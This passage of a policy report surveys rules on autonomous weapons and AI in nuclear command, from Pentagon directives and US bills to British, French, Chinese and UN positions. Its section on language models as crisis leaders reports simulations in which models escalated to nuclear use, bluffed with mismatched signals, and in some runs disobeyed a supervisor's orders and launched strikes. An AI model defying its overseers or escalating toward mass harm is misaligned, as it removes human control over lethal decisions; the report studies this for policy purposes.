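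The new memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the standard of appropriate human judgment. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person who can halt a munition before it strikes meets that definition, and a person who can only reprogram the next munition after seeing what the first one hit may meet it too. The Pentagon could therefore follow the memorandum while keeping the present standard or adopting a weaker one.

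The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. It expressly creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can use it to sue the government.

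In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. In early December, three months after the deadline, the 2023 version of the directive was still the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it. A 2023 statute requires the department to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators could know about a new version before the public does.

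In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to strike. The revision is unclassified but has not been published, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

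A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both the statement and the chapter may be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. The doctrine also says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

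The rules on counter-drone weapons changed even faster. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September directs lawyers to complete reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

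A 10-day limit might be reasonable for a well-tested system, and the memo does not change the rules on using counter-drone weapons. But many autonomous counter-drone weapons would qualify for the directive's local-defence exemptions from senior review, leaving the legal and safety reviews as the main checks.

### Proposed laws in Congress

Congress could make parts of the directive harder to change by putting them in a statute. Its best opportunity is the annual defence authorization bill, which sets policy for the armed forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, five days after the presidential memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee would write the existing review process into law, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

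The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a second standard, that the department would have to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". On its own, this second standard might require less than human control, because people can accept responsibility for weapons they cannot stop.

The committee's more specific requirements are stronger. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and give their controllers enough data to monitor them. A munition that nobody can contact after launch would be hard to reconcile with a duty to allow supervision, unless lawyers decided that a timer or preset limits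 were enough.

The records could help investigators find out why a munition hit the wrong vehicle. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one unit found that its munitions misidentified farm trailers as tanks, the repository could help warn other units. The bill would keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The Senate text largely follows a bill that the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, and it borrows from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced separate bills. Just Security describes proposals that range from design and testing standards to bans on certain uses, including one that would match the level of human judgement to the expected risk to life. The committee's text has less specific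 protections against domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills.

None of this was law by early December 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to agree on and pass a common text, and that disputes over spending and Iran made the outcome uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

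Another clause in the Senate bill would create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems. The House bill has no such clause, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon was nevertheless planning to establish the command by October 2027. Congress could accept either this clause or the rules on human judgement without the other.

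The next Congress may take up the rules if this one drops them. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee from January. A new bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The committee's Republican majority accepted Reed's language in June, which suggests that it has some support in both parties.

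### Britain, France and China

Other states have published their own standards, which differ more in wording than in practice. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulations. In a joint operation, each ally might approve the same munition under a different test.

The United Kingdom's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising a weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. Like the American standard, the policy does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that tells staff how to apply the policy. The directive covers AI throughout the ministry, so it can include targeting software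 that Directive 3000.09 probably leaves out. It also requires the ministry's main branches to appoint senior officers responsible for the proper use of AI.

France refuses to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2019 the defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine beyond all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond the limits people have set, and can act without a human commander assessing the situation. The committee would allow partially autonomous weapons, which can identify and engage targets within limits that the command has set after assessing the situation.

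France would probably permit the tank-hunting munition if its software stayed fixed and its commander chose the area and time. France's renunciation of "fully autonomous" weapons therefore covers much less than the phrase might suggest.

China's definition is narrower still. Its 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks lists five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the circumstances, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons with these features as "unacceptable" and regulating "acceptable" weapons, which remain under human control.

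Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. A munition that shuts down after half an hour, or one whose software does not learn in the field, would apparently fall outside the ban. China can therefore support the ban and keep most of the autonomous weapons that worry its rivals. China is not known to have published an internal procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09, so rivals have little evidence of how its armed forces test or approve weapons.

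The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. According to its introductory text, international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a civilian police force, the Act can apply to the police's use of it but not the army's.

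### How easily each kind of rule changes

Statutes, directives and doctrine can contain similar words but differ in who can rewrite them and who will notice.

| | US statute | US directive | US joint doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | The department's leaders, or the president by order | Senior military leaders |
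| How fast | Usually months or years | Weeks or months, if leaders give it priority | Often years |
| How publicly | Legislators publish the text and vote on it | The department can choose whether to publish | The current targeting doctrine is unpublished |
| Who enforces it | Congress, through money, hearings and audits; seldom the courts | Officials in the chain of command | Commanders, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances |

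The main advantage of a statute over a military directive would be that a later secretary of defense could not remove the requirement alone. The statute would not necessarily be stronger in practice. If Congress required "appropriate" human judgement without defining it, the Pentagon would still interpret the word. Secrecy would limit what the public could learn about classified programs, and someone harmed by a weapon abroad would struggle to sue in an American court.

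Frequent revision has benefits for the state's own commanders. A directive that took ten years to change could leave testers with outdated methods, while an annual review could add what they had learned from failures. The same flexibility makes the directive a weaker guide for rivals. Suppose each review carries a 10% chance that officials will remove a limit on which a rival relies. If they review the directive once in ten years, the limit has a 90% chance of surviving the decade. If they review it every year, and the chances are independent, its probability of surviving ten reviews is:

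0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The figures are illustrative, and annual reviews would probably lead to smaller changes than reviews held once a decade. But a rival navy designing ships to last 30 years would be unwise to rely on a limit that the Pentagon could remove next summer.

Publishing a directive still gives rivals useful information. They can learn from the 2023 directive that the United States permits autonomous weapons, which kinds need senior approval, and that a defensive gun on an uncrewed boat may be exempt. A foreign captain who knows this has good reason to stay away from such a boat, but can't tell whether an unpublished version has already replaced the directive.

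## Commitments to keep humans in nuclear decisions

States have the most reason to want predictable rivals when it comes to nuclear weapons, because a leader warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Most nuclear-armed states now say publicly that a human will make that decision. They have said much less about the software that may inform the leader or carry out the order.

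### Where AI can enter the nuclear chain

Automation and AI have been part of nuclear command, control and communications systems for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Machine learning could extend their role at almost every stage. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, see possible uses in early warning, intelligence, command and communications, and delivery vehicles.

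*Early warning* begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects coming over the horizon. A classifier could help distinguish missile launches from fires and reflected sunlight. If it misclassifies a signal, everyone who later relies on the warning starts with false information.

Intelligence software can search satellite images for an enemy's mobile missile launchers, which may be dangerous even when the software works perfectly. Su and colleagues warn that better tracking, combined with accurate conventional missiles, could make a country fear losing its nuclear weapons and tempt it to use them early in a crisis. If the tracking software belongs to a conventional force, a promise about nuclear command would not cover it.

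Planning software could match weapons to targets and draft the options that a leader sees. If it omitted an option, such as waiting another five minutes, the leader might never know that it had been left out.

*Communications* networks carry the order to the crews and prove it is genuine. Software can route messages around damaged links and look for intruders. A mistake could block a real order or, much worse, pass on a false one.

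*Delivery* comes last, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia says it has tested, would have to steer itself across an ocean after a crew released it.

Outsiders know little about which of these uses states have adopted. SIPRI (2026) compared China, India and the United States using technical journals, press coverage and industry reports because official policy was unclear. A president could keep sole authority over launch while software determined which sensor signals were classified as missiles and how much confidence the briefing expressed.

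### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow. His job was to report to his superiors, who would have had a few minutes to advise the Soviet leadership. He had no power to launch anything himself. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

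Petrov later said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He admitted he had not been sure.

Some invented figures show what his knowledge added. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the probability that an alarm is real is:

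(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

About 99 in 100 such alarms would be false, even though the system detects 99% of attacks. On the worst day of a crisis, when the chance of an attack was 1 in 100, the same alarm would have about a 91% chance of being real.

Sensor data alone therefore cannot show how far to believe an alarm. Somebody has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, and Petrov did so from what he knew about strategy. But this kind of judgement is also dangerous. A satellite is as likely to mistake sunlight for missiles during a crisis as at any other time, but a sensible officer would be much readier to believe it then. US-Soviet relations were already bad that September, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Another officer might have passed the warning on, so Petrov's good judgement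 that night is weak evidence of how officers generally behave.

AI might have helped Petrov if engineers had trained it to recognise sunlight on clouds. But Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that little data exists for training or testing nuclear command software, so good results in simulations may not carry over to real operations. They also worry about automation bias in officers under pressure, because a model's advice can appear more objective than a colleague's.

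Software that interprets several sensors at once creates a further problem. Petrov could check the satellites against the radars because they failed for different reasons. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. If one program interprets both sets of data, a single flaw could trigger both alarms, which the leader would see as two separate confirmations. Such double false alarms could then occur on nearly one day in 1,000.

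### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. The system entered service in 1985. According to the most detailed accounts, from former Soviet officers and Western researchers who interviewed them, the leadership could switch it on during a crisis. Perimeter would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and check whether its links to the military leadership still worked.

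If the Soviet Perimeter system detected explosions and communication links had failed, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it. Other accounts describe a more automatic system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but outsiders cannot tell how it works today.

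Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible after a real attack, but it could also help prevent retaliation for a false alarm, as Petrov's judgement did. A leader who trusts that his forces will respond even if he is dead has less reason to fire at the first warning, and can wait to see whether any missiles land. Automation late in the chain could therefore give people earlier in the chain more time to decide. But the last decision might then fall to junior officers in a bunker, who would know very little and have no one to ask.

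### What governments have promised, in order of legal force

Only one of the main public commitments is a statute. Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists include the validation of orders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

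This wording covers communications and execution, which most pledges omit. It does not mention early warning or advice to the president. It also does not define a positive human action, so the Pentagon could argue that pressing a key to accept a computer's message is enough. The section states a policy in general terms, so it would be hard to enforce in court. The Senate's pending bill would also keep AI out of the launch decision.

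The most detailed international text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. The resolution "demands" that human control and oversight "is maintained over command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", pending their total elimination, but it creates no legal obligation.

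The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to explain how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows. Rivals would learn much more from such an explanation than from a one-line pledge. The preamble raises concerns that AI could leave less time to respond and could produce flawed or misleading information, neither of which the pledges about launch address.

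The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani summarise the reasons some of these states gave. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan objected that the text ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose about them.

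The objection about benefits has some merit. The resolution mentions opportunities only for disarmament and risk reduction, and software that prevented a false alarm like Petrov's would benefit a command system. But this seems a weak reason to vote against a text whose main demand resembles the three Western governments' own policy. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding resolution. Pakistan's objection is stronger, because software that searches for missile launchers can threaten a small arsenal without being part of any nuclear command system.

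The earlier pledges by individual governments are political commitments. The fullest is in a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in July 2022 to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The three states promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some early-warning and planning software. The US Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment that October, promising to keep a human "in the loop". Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promised, more loosely, "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times.

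A unilateral statement can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the ruling depended on France's intention to be bound, and such an intention would be hard to prove from a paper on "principles and responsible practices".

When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the best-known pledge of its kind but also one of the narrowest, because it covers the decision and not the information behind it. The two leaders signed no joint document, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

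| State | Public position on human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Actions that inform and execute the decision (2022); the decision (2024); execution (statute, 2024) | Against |
| United Kingdom, France | Actions that inform and execute the decision (2022) | Against |
| China | The decision (2024) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Actions that inform and execute the decision (2024) | Abstained |
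| India | The decision (2026) | Abstained |
| Russia | No comparable pledge known | Against |
| Israel | No comparable pledge known | Against |
| North Korea | No comparable pledge known; a 2022 law provides for "automatic" retaliation | Against |

Pakistan appears in the table because it endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a declaration from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The declaration repeats the wording of the 2022 working paper, and over 60 countries endorsed it. According to Su and colleagues, China attended the summit but did not endorse the declaration.

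The United States has been less consistent than its row suggests. In February 2023 it included the same wording in a draft declaration on military AI, but removed it before the launch that November because consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed much more discussion. Resolution 80/23 attributes the wording to France and the United Kingdom alone, though the United States had signed the same paper. The resolution doesn't explain the omission, but its sponsors may have been unsure whether the Trump administration still stood by the 2022 text.

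### Where the talks stand

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so its parties agreed on no language about AI. Russia had blocked the final document at the 2022 conference, so the American, British and French paper never became part of an agreed text.

India, which had abstained on the resolution a year before, moved a little closer to the others that autumn. On 19 October its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

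On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about the use of AI in both command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The declaration records what these parties want, but it gives nuclear-armed rivals no information about each other's arsenals.

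The United States and China have kept talking, and they could in principle use the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 to ask about a nuclear system. However, the channel does not commit either country to a rule about who decides on a launch. The Lima statement remains their clearest shared public commitment, and one of the two leaders who made it has left office.

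The most important gap is Russia, which has not declared that only humans would control nuclear weapons. An American official publicly urged both Russia and China to do so in May 2024, and China did six months later. Russia's published nuclear doctrine assigns the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, which implies a human decision, but it does not mention AI or explain what happens if the president is dead. Perimeter was built for that case, so Russia's silence is more worrying than it would be from a country that had never had such a system. Russia's stated objection to resolution 80/23 was about where the discussion should start, which leaves room for talks among the nuclear-weapon states.

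### Language models as crisis leaders

A language model could one day draft a leader's options. Several researchers have gone further and had models play the leader in a simulated crisis.

In an early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries. Each day the models chose from a list of actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five showed statistically significant initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent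 or nuclear actions. Their makers have long since replaced all five, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

A 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues tested whether models would obey orders. In 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models, some models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and those with stronger reasoning were not reliably safer. This bears more directly on human control than Rivera's result because it suggests an instruction not to launch is a poor safeguard if the software is able to launch.

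Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a more elaborate contest for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match, so models could bluff. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

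At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. In 86% of the games, an accident carried an action further than the model had intended.

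The result of 20 out of 21 games does not establish a 95% chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. Even if the games were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%, and only for games of this design. They were not fully independent, because the same three models played all of them. The scenarios also began in a crisis and offered many ways to escalate. A model may treat such an exercise as fiction, in which a bold move has no terrible consequences.

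Payne's study also had no human players for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national security experts in an earlier war game about a fictional clash between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions.

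The deadline result may matter most for policy, because a nuclear warning always comes with a deadline. A model that passed months of testing without time pressure might give quite different advice under it. A president who followed that advice would still have kept the Lima pledge, having made the decision personally.

### What the pledges are worth

Leaders give up very little by promising to keep the launch decision for themselves, since few would want to hand it to a machine anyway. A rival learns almost nothing from a promise that almost any government would make, for the reason given in the earlier calculation about signatures. A rival would learn more if the promise came from a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, because that state has a motive to automate the decision. Russia and North Korea have not made this promise.

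Rivals also cannot check whether a state is keeping its commitment. Fujimoto and Benz contrast verifying limits on AI with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for software. A government is unlikely to let foreign engineers read the code in its warning centre, and even if it did, it could install a new version after they left. A launch circuit that works only when a person turns a key would be easier to inspect, but inspectors could not learn from it what information led the person to turn the key.

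The narrower pledges would also not have fixed the fault in 1983. The Soviet system already left the decision to people, and the danger came from the false satellite warnings they received.

Supporters reply that a shared minimum is still worth having. An official who opposes a plan to automate part of the launch process can point to the president's public promise, and a government that wanted to break its promise would have to do so openly or risk exposure. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, argues that comprehensive rules on military AI face large geopolitical obstacles, and that states should start with high-risk uses such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons. On this view, the pledges have an advantage in that rivals can agree on them because they require so little of states.

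Supporters also hope that a simple pledge will lead to more detailed talks. Su and colleagues want governments to move beyond the "human in the loop" and discuss how much control they need and which kinds of AI they should keep out of nuclear systems. Governments might usefully discuss whether a state would ever raise its alert level based on software alone, or whether officers can always see the raw sensor data. The 2022 working paper offers a starting point, since it also includes a promise to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". A rival could plan around a commitment to wait for two independent sensors, even if the rival could not fully verify it.

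There is little sign of such talks so far. China and India have accepted only the narrower wording about the decision itself, so the pledge has spread to more countries without becoming more demanding. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls resolution 80/23 a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit. The case for the pledges, that they are probably harmless and might lead to something better, is reasonable but modest.

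### Does doubt about automatic retaliation help?

Some strategists would dispute that the pledges are harmless. An enemy that hopes to win by killing a country's leaders has less to gain from attacking if it suspects that a machine would retaliate. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a version of this argument in 2019, when they proposed that the United States consider an automated response system of its own because faster missiles were reducing the time a president has to decide. A believable promise of human control would weaken this deterrent by making an enemy less likely to expect automated retaliation.

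The deterrent benefit of automatic retaliation has to be weighed against the risk of an accidental launch. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an enemy will try to destroy the leadership, and that fear of automatic retaliation would halve it, a reduction of 1 in 20,000. If the automatic system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, it adds twice as much risk as it removes. Nobody knows the real figures. The chance of a mistaken launch would be especially hard to estimate, because engineers cannot test the system under the conditions in which it is supposed to act.

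Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so a state could in theory deter its rivals without building an automatic system that might cause an accident. It would keep people in charge and leave its rivals unsure whether it had. The Soviet Union did nearly the reverse by building Perimeter and keeping it secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but hardly deter American ones. Bluffing is also risky, because a rival that believes in an automatic system may build one too, or try to disable the supposed system at the start of a crisis.

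In a 2022 law, North Korea openly threatens to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The phrase may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine, and the ambiguity probably suits the government.

Britain's system shows that a state does not need automation to leave an enemy unsure whether it would retaliate. Each new prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. An enemy can be fairly confident that a person wrote the order and that another person would carry it out, but it cannot know whether the order is to retaliate.

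## Political declarations and shared principles

The nuclear pledges are political commitments, meaning public promises that are not legally binding. Governments have also made broader commitments covering military AI in general, from weapons to software that plans supply routes. The two main examples are a declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and the texts of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

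### How a declaration reaches an army

A few governments usually write a declaration and then look for support. American defence and foreign affairs officials developed the 2023 declaration with allies and partners. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a yearly UN resolution on military AI. According to the Dutch delegate's remarks in a UN transcript, they revise their draft after bilateral talks, open consultations and meetings of a core group from several regions.

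A government endorses a declaration by telling the organisers that it agrees. It doesn't need a vote in parliament, and it can join months after the declaration is issued. It can also leave without notice, unlike a party to the landmine ban treaty.

A state's endorsement of a declaration changes its weapons only if someone inside the state turns it into an instruction. If a declaration calls for testing each system in the conditions where the army plans to use it, a defence ministry could issue a directive requiring its own testers to do so. The ministry could also write the requirement into a purchase contract, so that the maker of a tank-hunting munition is paid only after supplying test results for farmland, forest and snow. The contract would legally bind the company, even though the declaration does not legally bind the government. Negotiators could later copy the same words into a treaty.

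Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, use a well-known account of how norms spread. Advocates first frame a norm, then enough important states accept it that others follow, and finally it becomes part of how states normally behave. A norm spreads more easily when states find it acceptable, outsiders can check compliance, and somebody can enforce it. Declarations on military AI are mostly strong only on acceptability. Sweijs and Romansky also warn of "norm signalling", in which a state adopts a norm for its reputation without changing its behaviour.

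### The American declaration

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures. States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and senior officials should oversee the systems whose failure would matter most. Users should have enough training to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. States should define each system's use clearly, test the system within that use throughout its life, and keep documentation that their own defence staff can audit. They should also build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

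The declaration does not require anyone to approve an attack. It refers to "a responsible human chain of command and control" and to users making informed judgements. A commander whose army followed the declaration would therefore know more about the faults of a tank-hunting munition, but the text does not limit the munition's search area, flight time or error rate.

The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the declaration's ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) give a decent reason for this in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, their commentary on each measure. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration. The declaration covers payroll and promotion software as well as weapons, so the right amount of testing depends on how much harm a failure could do. But each state decides for itself what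 is appropriate, much as the Pentagon does under Directive 3000.09.

The measures describe what states "should" do. The declaration also lists six things that endorsing states "will" do, including carrying out the measures, continuing to talk, and releasing "appropriate information" about their progress. The promise to release information is the most likely to help a rival. However, Steene and Jenks explain that the auditing measure does not require access for anyone outside a state's own defence establishment, so a rival would depend on whatever the state chose to release.

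The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November. By March 2024, 54 had, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That month, 161 participants from 60 countries met to plan three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A UN Web TV listing for an undated side event, titled after the declaration, mentions expert exchanges, shared best practices and help for states with less experience.

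The process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The article mentions no formal withdrawal, so the United States may still be an endorser of the declaration, though it no longer organises the meetings. Its attitude has changed, however, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

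American commanders may notice little difference, because Directive 3000.09 still requires senior reviews and realistic tests of autonomous weapons. The loss is greater for endorsers that had no such rules and hoped to learn from the Pentagon how to write them.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The REAIM summits bring companies, academics and campaigners together with governments. The Netherlands started them in 2023, and each has produced a text for states to endorse.

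| Text | What it asks for on human control | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Human oversight of AI systems, allowing for people's limited time and capacity | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgement and control over the use of force | More than 60 | Yes | No |
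| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Decision-support systems that support human judgement and do not replace it | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

China rejected the Seoul text mainly because of its passage on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Two months later, Xi Jinping accepted a narrower nuclear pledge in Lima. China may therefore have objected to the breadth of the Seoul wording, or to making the promise at such a summit, rather than to the principle that humans should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

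The text REAIM (2026) produced in A Coruña is the most practical of the three. Under it, the proper degree of human involvement depends, among other things, on what the software does, where the army uses it, and how well trained and how tired its users are. Including fatigue is sensible because an officer who checks targets carefully at the start of a shift may approve them by habit ten hours later. The text also invites states to certify systems for particular uses, keep audit trails, report incidents and name an official responsible for AI.

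Unlike the American declaration, the text doesn't mention the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also no longer includes the passage on nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, finds that the text reflects two of the five main recommendations made by an expert commission that the Dutch government had set up. The text leaves out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

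Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of endorsing countries in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

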